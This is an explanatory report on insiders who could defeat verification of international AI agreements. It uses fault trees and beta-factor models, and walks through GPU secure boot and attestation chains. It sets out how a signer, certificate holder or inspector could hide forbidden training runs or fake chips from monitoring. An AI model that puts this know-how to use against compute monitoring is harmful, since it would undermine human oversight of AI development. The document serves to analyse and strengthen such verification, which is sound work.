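# Human single points of failure in verification regimes: key custodians, inspectors and vendor staff

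## What makes a person a single point of failure in verification?

A verification regime is the set of checks that parties to an agreement use to find out whether the others are keeping it. Researchers who design such regimes for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) usually combine several kinds of check, so that one may catch a violation that another misses. Many of the proposed checks rely on machines such as chips, monitors and sensors. But people write the software for those machines, hold their keys, inspect them and repair them, and several machines can depend on the same person. A human single point of failure is a person, or a group acting as one, whose failure alone defeats one or more checks.

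Suppose a data centre has three instruments that could catch a secret training run. The AI chips log the jobs they run, a network monitor samples the traffic between chips, and a sensor records how much power the chips draw. If all three accept software updates approved by the same engineer, she can drop the run from the log, make the monitor skip the matching traffic and lower the power readings. The Verifier then depends on her honesty, despite having three instruments.

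### Why an AI agreement would need checking

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count as verification any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. They compare the situation without it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating betray each other because neither can rely on the other. They also note that new ways of verifying missiles, late in the Cold War, helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. AI gives states a clear temptation to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the gains from a more capable system go mainly to whoever builds it, while the catastrophic risks fall on everybody. A state might therefore break an agreement that it would like everyone, itself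 included, to keep.

The literature calls the party whose compliance is in question the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. A Prover can be a company or a state, and a Verifier can be a rival government or an international body. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would probably be both Prover and Verifier, which matters a good deal when asking whom a key custodian works for.

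Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on getting around the checks. This assumption applies to staff as much as to the chips and enclosures that engineers normally strengthen in response. Such a state will look for the cheapest way in, and bribing or threatening one employee may cost far less than breaking the hardware.

### Six layers, "largely independent"

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for stacking checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They split the job into four claims that a Verifier has to test: the Prover's declared computing work happened as declared, that work has the properties the rules require, the known data centres do nothing large that the Prover has left undeclared, and there are no hidden data centres. They identify six verification layers,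 each a family of similar methods that covers all four claims and so could, when complete, detect a violation on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips produce signed records of the models, data and code they run | Suppliers the Verifier may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
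| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals; trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work and check that the totals add up | Unsolved technical problems and limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the Verifier in confidence | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | The Verifier questions employees and looks for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
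| National intelligence | States use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described these layers as "largely independent", with substantial redundancy between them, but they also said that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The technologies were still not ready in December 2026, when David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues for using export controls, which need some of the same checks, as a trial run.

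Baker and colleagues built the layers by grouping methods with similar assumptions and trade-offs, keeping the groups as separate as they could. This is a sensible way to separate technical failures, since a flaw in a chip's security circuitry should not affect a power meter. But the grouping does not consider who approves the chip's software and who approves the meter's, and the paper expressly leaves aside which organisations should carry out the protocols. The claim that the layers are independent is therefore about mechanisms, and it could be entirely right while the imaginary data centre above could still exist.

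Designers also have some reason to rely on the same people for several layers of verification. In an appendix on security, Baker and colleagues observe that many of the technical methods face the same security challenges and might share solutions. Shared solutions would save years of work, and a well-tested common design may well be safer than three hurried ones, but several layers would then depend on one design team and perhaps one signing office. How much redundancy remains depends on how often the shared person fails compared with everything else.

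The plan has some protection against this. Both sides would vet the taps and sensors and in many cases keep them off the internet, so a bad update could not reach every data centre overnight. The three layers that rely on personnel are also supposed to protect the three technical ones, because tampering requires people, who tend to talk. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would by default learn of a change to an existing chip's design, and that the change would need several layers of sign-off.

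However, that argument is strong only where sabotage needs a conspiracy. A person who already has the authority to act alone has no accomplices who might report her. The people who carry out the forbidden AI work might still report it, and there may be many of them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they also expect automation of AI research to reduce such numbers. With a single signer and a small, heavily automated project, very few people would be able to report to the whistleblower programme.

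### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Much of a custodian's power comes from a handful of devices and procedures that are simpler than their names.

A **public-key signature** depends on a matched pair of keys, one that the owner keeps secret and one that they publish. A computer combines a message with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and that nobody has altered the message. A valid signature shows that someone used the secret key, but not who used it or whether they should have.

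A **certificate** is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A chip maker can issue one for every chip it produces, so that strangers can later recognise the chip's signatures. Someone who can misuse the maker's certificate-signing key can issue a valid certificate for a chip the maker never made.

**Firmware** is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip or device. Many chips run only firmware signed with an approved key, an arrangement called secure boot. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor typically gives this approval.

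A **hardware security module (HSM)** is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it to sign files without releasing it. A thief must break the device open to copy the key, but an employee with permission to use the device can make it sign the wrong file without tampering with it.

**Attestation** is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The device computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it, and the Verifier compares the fingerprint with a list of those from approved software. Someone has to draw up that list. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier produce the reference values together if neither trusts the chip's designer to do it.

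### Four jobs and four ways to fail in them

A *firmware signer* is anyone who can get firmware signed so that devices accept it as genuine, even if they don't hold the signing key. For example, if a signing system automatically signs whatever the release manager submits, the release manager is a firmware signer.

An *attestation-key holder* controls the keys that ensure what devices report can be trusted, either the devices' own keys or the ones that certify them. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the risk with a proposal in which each AI chip proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, using a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted that key could put it in a decoy, which would keep answering from the declared data centre while the real chip was used elsewhere.

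The *inspector* examines a site, its equipment or its records for the Verifier or an international body. In the low-technology scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors compare a random sample of chips with a registry, and cameras monitor the chips between visits. If a treaty came before the new hardware, verification would depend most on inspectors.

A *vendor engineer* makes, installs or maintains the chips or the verification equipment. Precise monitoring might take a sensor or a tap for every AI chip in a data centre. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would mean producing and installing millions of devices, so there would be many installers. There are few designers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, describes "a small group of engineers" at work on the technology. A dishonest designer can therefore compromise every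 rack, while a dishonest installer can compromise only the racks he works on.

A person is a single point of failure if the regime would miss a violation when that person fails and everything else works. Most people in these jobs will not meet that definition. An inspector usually does not if a colleague independently repeats the count. Five signers who approve whatever their manager forwards effectively act as one person, so the regime still has a single point of failure.

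People in all four jobs can fail in four ways.

- **Disloyalty** is deliberate: the person acts against the party that relies on them, for money, out of conviction or on instructions. Baker and colleagues concede that bribery could defeat the guards around a jointly secured computing cluster, though they add that a Prover already runs that risk in its own data centres.
- **Error** needs no motive. A signer approves the wrong file, or an inspector writes down the wrong serial number.
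- **Coercion** turns an honest person by threat. Baker and colleagues take it seriously enough to suggest that employees check their employer's declarations on a screen that the Prover's representative cannot see, which would make intimidation harder.
- **Absence or loss** covers the custodian who dies, resigns, fails to get a visa or mislays the only card that unlocks the key.

These kinds of failure are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Background checks may screen out some disloyal people, but they will not stop a tired engineer from clicking on the wrong file. Requiring five people for every signature makes it more likely that someone's illness will block one.

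### Loyal to whom?

Disloyalty is hard to judge in a treaty between rivals because there is no neutral standard for it. Suppose a chip company in the Prover's country employs a firmware signer who has a spotless record and has passed government vetting twice. A security official asks him, in the national interest, to sign an update that leaves certain jobs out of the chips' logs, and he does. His employer and his government have no complaint about him, but for the Verifier he is the point of failure.

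Ordinary corporate security is little help here because it is designed to catch people who betray their own organisation. Baker and colleagues have to plan for chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all colluding against an outside Verifier, coordinated by their government. They also expect a careful violator to confine the secret to a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance. So the vetting that reassures a state about a custodian may show the Verifier only that the custodian will follow the state's orders.

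Calling any of these people "trusted" is incomplete without saying who trusts them and to do what. An employee who reports a hidden training run has betrayed her employer, but a whole layer of verification depends on her doing so. The Verifier may completely trust an engineer to install network taps, while the Prover sees a foreigner with access to its most valuable machines who might be there to steal a model or sabotage a cluster.

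### Three kinds of harm

The obvious harm is that a violation goes unnoticed, and an insider can cause this without defeating every check. Baker and colleagues reason that a regime is about as strong as its coverage of the least well-guarded of the four claims, because a Prover needs only one way to evade it. If one vendor's staff can disable every available check for undeclared work in known data centres, it hardly matters how well the regime searches for hidden ones.

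A person can also cause a false accusation. An attestation-key holder could sign a false record of a forbidden job, and an inspector could misread an accurate one. Whistleblower rewards give people a reason to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. The accused party could face serious consequences well before anyone proves anything. Baker and colleagues' options for handling ambiguous evidence begin with a request for clarification and rise to more intrusive inspection, and in extreme cases to a demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A rival might therefore bribe someone to cause a false accusation and slow a competitor down.

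The last harm is that *the system cannot operate*. Some proposals would have AI chips throttle themselves unless they regularly receive a licence, a signed confirmation of compliance. If the only person who can sign licences disappears, lawful data centres slow down along with unlawful ones. For a variant in which the Prover's own chips approve the licences while the Verifier watches, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backup chips in highly secure storage in case someone sabotages the first set.

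One person's failure can expose the Verifier to more than one kind of error. When a custodian loses a key and a data centre stops sending valid attestations, the Verifier cannot tell at first whether the cause is an accident or the start of a concealed training run. It may miss a violation if it waits, or demand a shutdown and punish a Prover whose only mistake was giving the key to one person.

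## How are shared people found, and how much do they weaken layered checks?

An organisation chart seldom shows that a key has only one holder, or that two instruments get their updates from the same desk. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors look for such hidden dependencies with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident (the "top event") and works back through the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1981, explains how to reduce such a diagram to its minimal cut sets. A *minimal cut set* is a group of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were absent. One of the handbook's worked examples, a pressure tank, has three minimal cut sets with one failure each and ten with two.

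The method needs few changes to apply to people. The top event becomes a forbidden training run that the Verifier misses, and the failures are those of signers, installers, inspectors and analysts.

### From outputs to names

The search has four steps.

1. List everything that each verification layer delivers to the Verifier: signed logs, traffic samples, power readings, employees' reports, interview notes, intelligence assessments.
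2. For each of these outputs, name the people who can change it, sign it, install or calibrate the equipment behind it, interpret it or suppress it.
3. Merge people who share an employer, a manager, a government or a screen, if one order or one mistake could reach all of them.
4. Look for the smallest sets of people whose failure defeats every layer.

Reviewers who look only for holders of secret keys will miss some of the people several checks depend on. One of the handbook's examples of a shared cause is an operator who has miscalibrated all the sensors, which requires no secret. The analyst who decides which power readings count as suspicious and the clerk who forwards them can also affect several checks.

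Merging takes the most judgement. The handbook's technique is to code each component in thirteen categories, including manufacturer, location and exposure to maintenance errors. A computer program can then pick out the cut sets whose members all have the same entry in some category. The same coding works for people, with employer, manager, government and screen as the categories. But a shared entry shows only that a dependency is possible, since two engineers at one company may still check each other's work rigorously. According to the handbook, deciding which of the flagged sets need action is the most difficult and time-consuming step.

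People share a screen if they all see the evidence through the same display or report. Ten analysts will all miss a reading that somebody deleted before it reached them. People count as sharing a government if they would follow its instructions to act against the Verifier.

### An imagined data-centre agreement

Suppose two rival states ban training runs above a certain size and let each other check their data centres, using all six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. A release manager at the chip vendor approves the chips' firmware. A joint equipment office designs the network taps and sensors, and one of its engineers signs the firmware for both. One cluster of trusted computers analyses the data they collect. The Verifier sends an inspector to check the seals on the equipment and a liaison officer to meet employees. An intelligence officer in the Verifier's capital handles the sixth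 layer, and a head of assessment receives everything and reports to ministers.

| Role | Chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors | Whistle-blowers | Interviews | Intelligence | Layers the person can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager, chip vendor | Signs | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Firmware signer, equipment office | – | Signs | Signs | – | – | – | 2 |
| Operator of the trusted cluster | – | Interprets | Interprets | – | – | – | 2 |
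| Inspector | Checks seals | Checks seals | Checks seals | – | – | – | 3 |
| Liaison officer | – | – | – | Receives reports | Asks questions | – | 2 |
| Intelligence officer | – | – | – | – | – | Interprets | 1 |
| Head of assessment | Can suppress | Can suppress | Can suppress | Can suppress | Can suppress | Can suppress | 6 |

The agreement is imaginary, but several of the overlaps come from the published plan. Baker and colleagues propose using trusted clusters to analyse data from both taps and sensors. Under their plan, inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures around those devices, and the chips would need random inspections too unless they are tamper-proof. One inspectorate could therefore easily end up inspecting all three technical layers. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of questions similar to those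 for whistleblowers, which makes it natural to give both jobs to the same officers.

The table assumes the Prover is trying to evade verification. An inspector who ignores broken seals defeats three layers only because the Prover has presumably broken the seals. For the same reason, the table leaves out the Prover's security service, which would intimidate whistleblowers, coach interviewees and hunt for spies. The Verifier expects these efforts, so their effects belong in the estimate of how often the three personnel layers miss a violation. But the service does make those layers less independent than they look, since if it can hide a project from one of them, it can probably hide it from the others.

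Installers are not included because each works on only part of a data centre. This limit gives less protection than it seems to, because a Prover that knows which part an installer works on can put the forbidden run there.

### The smallest sets

The head of assessment is the only person who forms a minimal cut set alone. The inspector, the liaison officer and the intelligence officer form a set of three. In two further sets, each of four people, the release manager and either the equipment office's signer or the cluster operator replace the inspector.

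Now suppose the inspector and the liaison officer both send their reports home through the head of the Verifier's mission, who may edit them. The mission head can then defeat five of the six layers alone, and the sixth with the intelligence officer's help. Defeating all six therefore takes two people instead of three, even though the equipment is unchanged.

Both problems are easy to fix in principle. The inspector and the liaison officer can report separately, and a second assessment office outside the first one's chain of command can receive its own copy of every output. No single person could then defeat all six layers, although the two heads of assessment could still do so together.

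According to the handbook, a designer can use the list of cut sets to test a system against the rule that no single component may cause the system to fail. The system passes if no cut set has only one member. A designer can apply the same test to human errors alone, and a treaty could adopt the human version of the rule word for word.

Reactor analysts often compute only the sets of one, two or perhaps three failures, because larger sets take a lot of computing and seem too unlikely to matter. That habit would do harm here. If independent failures each have a probability of one in a thousand, a pair has a probability of one in a million and a triple one in a billion. In a six-layer regime that nobody has compromised, all six layers must fail for a violation to be missed, so an analyst following this practice would never examine that combination. The handbook makes an exception for large sets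 that seem vulnerable to a common cause, and this exception clearly applies to a verification regime with shared staff.

The search for shared people also has to cover each of the four claims that the Verifier tests, and the claim that there are no hidden data centres involves people who are not in the table. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that refuse to run forbidden work wherever they are, but note that these give assurance only after someone has tracked down the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by less technical means. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that counting chips on site and having chips report their own location both rely on a secure supply chain. They see that chain's narrowness as an advantage because it makes monitoring practical. It also means that rather few people will do the monitoring, and whoever counts the chips leaving a factory could matter for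 several layers at once.

### What one shared person costs

Most shared people can defeat only some of the layers. The remaining layers may still catch the violation, or they may miss it without anyone defeating them. A list of cut sets made up only of people leaves this out, but a short formula can account for it.

Let n be the number of layers and m the probability that any one of them misses a violation. A shared person fails with probability q, and that failure disables k of the layers. If the person fails, the violation goes unnoticed when the other n−k layers all miss it, which has probability m^(n−k). If the person does not fail, all n layers have to miss it, which has probability m^n. Weighting the two cases gives

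P(miss) = q·m^(n−k) + (1−q)·m^n

Suppose six layers each miss three violations in ten, and a shared person fails one time in fifty (n = 6, m = 0.3, q = 0.02). These inputs are invented, because no AI agreement exists from which anyone could measure them.

| Layers disabled (k) | Example from the imagined agreement | Chance of a miss | Compared with no shared person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0007 | 1 |
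| 1 | Release manager | 0.0008 | 1.05 times |
| 2 | Equipment signer | 0.0009 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | Inspector | 0.0013 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | – | 0.0025 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | Mission head | 0.0067 | 9 times |
| 6 | Head of assessment | 0.021 | 28 times |

The damage grows much faster than the number of layers a shared person can disable. Someone who can disable two layers hardly changes the result, because four working layers remain. Each further layer multiplies the shared person's contribution by 1/m, which here is a little over three. With these inputs, that contribution is smaller than everything else combined at three layers and larger at four. A designer who cannot remove every overlap should therefore start with the people who reach most of the layers, and can probably tolerate quite a few who reach only two.

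The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose the head of assessment is the shared person. Cutting every layer's miss rate from 0.3 to 0.1 would be very hard, and would lower the overall chance of a miss only from 0.0207 to 0.0200. Better vetting that halves her chance of failing would lower it to about 0.011. Removing one layer from her control, for instance by sending the intelligence assessment straight to ministers, would lower it to 0.0067 and cost almost nothing.

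Shared people account for a larger share of the risk of a missed violation as the technology improves. When each layer misses three violations in ten, the inspector raises the overall chance of a miss by 70 per cent. When each layer misses one in ten, she multiplies it by 21. The overall chance is then only about 0.00002, but nearly all of it comes from her.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the layers have equal miss rates, that they fail independently apart from the one shared person, and that her failure disables all k layers completely. It also leaves out false accusations and data centres that have to stop working because a custodian has vanished. The hardest assumption to defend is that q is fixed, regardless of whether the Prover is planning a violation.

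### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simpler relative of this formula. Karl Fleming, of the reactor company General Atomic, introduced the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s for redundant safety systems whose parts might all fail together. The model divides the failures of each part in two: a fraction β come from a cause that takes out every part at once, and the rest strike each part separately. If each of n parts fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is roughly

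P(all fail) ≈ β·p + ((1−β)·p)^n

The two formulas give nearly the same result when the shared person can defeat every layer. With the head of assessment in place, each layer fails with a probability of about 0.314, counting her failures as well as its own. She accounts for 0.02 of that, so β is about 0.06. This arrangement makes a missed violation 28 times as likely, even though only about 6 per cent of each layer's failures have a shared cause, a figure that a treaty negotiator would probably find reassuring.

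The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure disables every part in a group. This suits the head of assessment, but it would exaggerate the harm that an inspector with three layers could do. The model also puts each part in only one group, whereas the chip layer in the imagined agreement depends on a release manager who affects no other layer, an inspector who affects two others, and a head of assessment who affects five others. Later versions of the model allow for overlapping groups. Estimating β is a larger difficulty. Engineers usually do so from operating records, which are scarce even for software in nuclear plants and don't exist for the key custodians of an AI treaty.

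### Can anyone put a number on betrayal?

Unlike a pump, a person can choose when to fail and for whose benefit. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this difference makes reactor-style calculations misleading for terrorism, and most of their argument applies equally to a state that recruits insiders.

Their simplest examples concern attackers who have seen the defender's estimates. One attacker avoids the attacks ranked most likely, assuming the defender has prepared for them, and the least likely, assuming they are too hard. He picks the one in the middle, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker has no idea what will work and tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. That ranking turns out to be right, but a random one would have too. In a separate contribution to the same journal issue, Brown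 and Cox conclude that a judged probability of attack can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it.

Secrecy is a poor defence in an AI agreement because both sides would vet the equipment and negotiate the procedures. The Prover would therefore know the layout of the regime about as well as the Verifier.

Of these examples, a patient attacker, who waits until the chance of success is high enough, has the worst implications for the shared-person formula. A Prover could approach the inspector first and begin the forbidden run only once she has agreed to help. The chance that she has failed is then 1 when the run begins, rather than 0.02. The Verifier misses such a violation with probability 0.027, more than twenty times the figure in the table. If the Prover has recruited the head of assessment instead, the Verifier always misses it.

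A Prover can also approach several people. If ten people could each defeat every layer, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of agreeing to help, the Prover would have an 18 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. This strategy is limited because anyone who refuses could report the attempt.

Even without seeing the Verifier's estimates, a Prover can make them wrong by doing its own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who must choose between attack A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and attack B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Under standard analysis, the defender expects attack B and spends the whole budget on it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he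 learns it won't and switches to A. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. A state does this kind of research when it looks into people's debts, affairs and relatives abroad before approaching anyone. Guarding only the person who seems likeliest to give in may therefore be worse than guarding several people moderately well.

Defenders of the numbers can concede that perhaps nobody knows whether q is 0.02 or 0.002, and still argue that the head of assessment clearly ranks as a bigger problem than the release manager. The *Fault Tree Handbook* treats its own results similarly. It says that "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" and, where parts may depend on one another, recommends using the figures only for relative evaluations.

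That advice concerns unintended failures, however, and an adversary can change the rankings as well as the numbers. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, the decision analyst Gregory Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can produce a different ranking and may understate the risk. He prefers to model what the adversary wants and how it would respond to each defence. The reply therefore needs checking case by case.

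In the imagined agreement, the head of assessment adds about 38 times as much to the chance of a miss as the inspector does, if both are equally likely to fail. She would remain the bigger problem even if the inspector were thirty times as easy to corrupt. That factor of 38 depends on how good the layers are, and falls to nine if each layer misses half of all violations. The head of assessment adds only 3.3 times as much as the mission head. That ranking is unreliable, because the mission head lives in the Prover's country, within reach of its security service, and might well be three or four times as easy to blackmail.

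Records of past betrayals may not settle such questions either. Brown and Cox construct a hypothetical history in which attacks of type B were more likely to succeed for both elite and ordinary attackers, yet type A had the higher overall success rate. Elite attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Overall, A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and B only 11 per cent, because elite attackers had mostly chosen A and ordinary ones had mostly chosen B. Insider cases could mislead in the same way if intelligence services have mostly approached one profession and petty criminals another.

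Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts predicting the behaviour of nations and political leaders did slightly worse than random guessing. This is limited evidence about insiders, because judging whether an employee can be trusted is a different task from forecasting what a government will do. But anyone who claims to be able to tell a 1 per cent chance of treason from a 3 per cent chance surely bears the burden of proof.

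Their alternative to looking for the right probability is for the defender to write down the whole range of probabilities that the adversary might be acting on, and choose the defence whose worst result over that range is least bad. They add that a partial understanding is good enough when further detail would not change the decision. This is often true of shared people. If the Prover has bought the head of assessment, a regime that depends on her misses every violation. Adding a second assessment office that the Prover has not bought, with the same six layers, brings the chance of a miss back to 0.0007. The case for a second office is therefore much the same whether her price is low or high. The choice between extra protection for the mission head and extra protection for the inspector does depend on guesses about the two of them, so it is sensible to spread the money or, better, to stop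 routing their reports through one person.

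## What can the holders of firmware-signing and attestation keys undo?

In the imagined agreement, the chip vendor's release manager could defeat only one of six verification layers, which made her one of the smaller problems. That count doesn't measure how much her company does within the layer. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, signs its chips' firmware, vouches for each chip's identity and publishes the list of software that counts as genuine. Its staff can therefore affect both the evidence from a chip and the standard a Verifier uses to judge it.

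### From power-on to running software

Secure boot makes a chip run only approved firmware. It depends on the *hash* of a public key, which the manufacturer irreversibly records at the factory by blowing microscopic fuses in the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. When the chip is switched on, it goes through four steps.

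1. The chip runs its boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon that no update can change.
2. The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware from rewritable memory, together with a public key and a signature. It computes the key's hash and compares it with the one in the fuses.
3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes this check fail, and the chip refuses to run it.
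4. Firmware that passes then checks the next piece in much the same way, and so on until the whole system is running.

Each piece relies on the one before it, so anyone who can sign the first piece can switch off all the later checks.

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the process for the H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), from driver code, patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The GPU's boot ROM checks the firmware of a small security processor, and on some systems a separate security chip checks it too. The security processor then checks the first firmware of the processor that manages the GPU, and this firmware checks the rest. A third processor, which produces attestation reports, starts last. The driver code suggests that this order may have changed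 in the next generation, Blackwell.

The separate security chip protects against a fault in one of the two checkers. It probably wouldn't stop a bad file that NVIDIA has signed, because both checkers would find a valid signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) confirm in NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Blackwell GPUs and Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

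Some of this firmware comes bundled with ordinary driver releases. Customers get security fixes quickly this way, but NVIDIA has to sign new firmware often. It can hardly treat each signature as a rare, formal event if customers expect regular updates.

### The people behind one signature

Several people decide what a single key signs. Their job titles vary between companies, and one person may hold more than one of the jobs.

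| Person | Normal job | How they could get bad code signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes and changes the source code | Hides a flaw that reviewers miss |
| Build engineer | Runs the computers that turn source code into the file a chip runs | Alters the file after reviewers have read the source |
| Release approver | Decides that a version is ready | Approves a version that should have failed |
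| HSM operator | Runs the hardware security module that holds the key | Submits a different file |

Only the operator of the hardware security module (HSM) needs access to the key, and the module can't detect whether a file is harmful. Signing systems commonly send the module only the file's hash, so even a conscientious operator sees a string of perhaps 64 characters and can't tell from it whether the file is harmful. Splitting the key among five holders would make it harder to steal, but all five might unknowingly approve the hash of a harmful file.

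Authorised people also get bad code signed by mistake. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a flawed module for UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern PCs and servers. Microsoft had signed the module with a key that many computers trust by default. An attacker could use the flaw to bypass secure boot on any machine that trusted the key, without having to steal the key.

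The formula for shared people used q for the probability that one person fails. For firmware, q should be the probability that anyone on the path fails. In an invented example where each of the four people independently has a 1-in-200 chance of passing something harmful that nobody else would catch, the path fails about 2 per cent of the time. Making the HSM operator perfectly reliable would lower this only to 1.5 per cent, so a company can spend a great deal on protecting its key and leave most of the risk in place.

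A Verifier that could rebuild the file exactly from source code would detect a swapped file, whoever had swapped it, but could still miss a flaw that a skilled developer had hidden in the source. NVIDIA has published parts of its software, including a driver component and a verification tool, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the GPU security elements remain closed. An outside government therefore could not yet repeat the build.

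### How a chip shows what it is running

Secure boot leaves no evidence for anyone outside the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the operator of a newly booted machine has implicitly trusted that the hardware vendors "did the right thing", and that attestation is the extra step that confirms it.

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key of its own. Some devices create this key internally, while others have factory equipment install it. The H100 keeps its key in fuses that only the attestation processor can read.
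2. NVIDIA's certificate system issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate belongs to a chain of five that leads up to NVIDIA's root certificate, which a verifier has to trust without further proof.
3. As the chip starts, it *measures* its software by computing hashes of the firmware and of important settings. It also mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key.
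4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a report. The chip returns the number with 64 measurement records, all signed with the attestation key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the chain of certificates, asks whether the issuer has withdrawn any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values for approved software.
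6. If everything matches, the verdict is positive, and the user can let the GPU start work.

How the key gets into the chip at the first step matters for a treaty. If factory equipment held a copy, someone at the factory could have kept it and later used it to impersonate the chip. If the chip created the key internally, the factory still has to certify the right public key. Either way, the factory needs at least one honest person or well-guarded machine.

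These steps are a serious obstacle for a data-centre operator, who can't load altered firmware without failing secure boot or imitate a GPU without a certified key. NVIDIA designed the system for cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. These customers already trust NVIDIA enough to use its chips, but a Verifier that is a rival state may trust NVIDIA as little as it trusts the operator.

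NVIDIA says measured and attested boot arrived only with the Hopper generation, so an agreement that covers older GPUs would have to check them in some other way.

### One company at every stage

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company runs its own certificate system for its devices. The separate security chips used in secure boot accept only certificates rooted in an NVIDIA root certificate. The reference values come from NVIDIA's driver and firmware builds, and the company signs and hosts them. Another NVIDIA service reports whether a certificate is still valid. NVIDIA's remote attestation service compares a chip's evidence with the reference values and issues a signed verdict.

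| Stage | Who controls it for current GPUs | Can a Verifier take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | NVIDIA and its manufacturers | No |
| Device certificate | NVIDIA | No |
| Firmware that takes part in measurement and reporting | NVIDIA | No |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | Only by keeping its own list, which requires inspecting the software |
| Certificate status | NVIDIA | Partly, by refusing certificates it distrusts |
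| Verdict | NVIDIA, or whoever runs a local verifier | Yes |

The verdict is the easiest stage to move to another company, but that company may still depend on the vendor's data. Intel, for example, offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, so customers need not send their evidence to NVIDIA's service. The verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

In the earlier example, the signer's government wants certain jobs left out of the chips' logs. A developer changes the firmware to omit them, and the signer signs the new version. The build process produces matching reference values, so nobody has to forge any. When the chip starts, it measures the firmware accurately and signs a truthful report. The measurements match the reference values, so the chip passes. Attestation has worked as designed, because the chip is running the software its maker released.

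There is no evidence that NVIDIA has done this, but the example shows how few people it could take. Because the build generates the reference values, if a lone developer hides a change that the reviewers miss, the company endorses that change too. The developer doesn't have to corrupt anyone in the department that publishes the values.

Someone who controls only one of these functions has less power, though the amount varies a good deal.

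| What the person controls | What they could do alone | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Make genuine chips omit log entries or invent them | Unfamiliar measurements, if honest code takes them |
| Device certificates | Vouch for a "chip" that is really a program on an ordinary computer | A physical count of the chips |
| Reference values | List bad firmware as good, or strike good firmware off | Secure boot stops unsigned firmware, but not the striking off |
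| Certificate status | Make lawful chips fail, or keep a stolen key looking valid | The Verifier's own records |
| Remote verdicts | Issue false verdicts | A local verifier |

The certificate issuer is the most dangerous of these people for a Verifier that never visits. The issuer can certify a fake chip that reports whatever its maker likes, including the published reference values, without anyone having to sign bad firmware. But a fake can't do the work of a real GPU or draw the same power, so inspections and power metering have a fair chance of exposing it.

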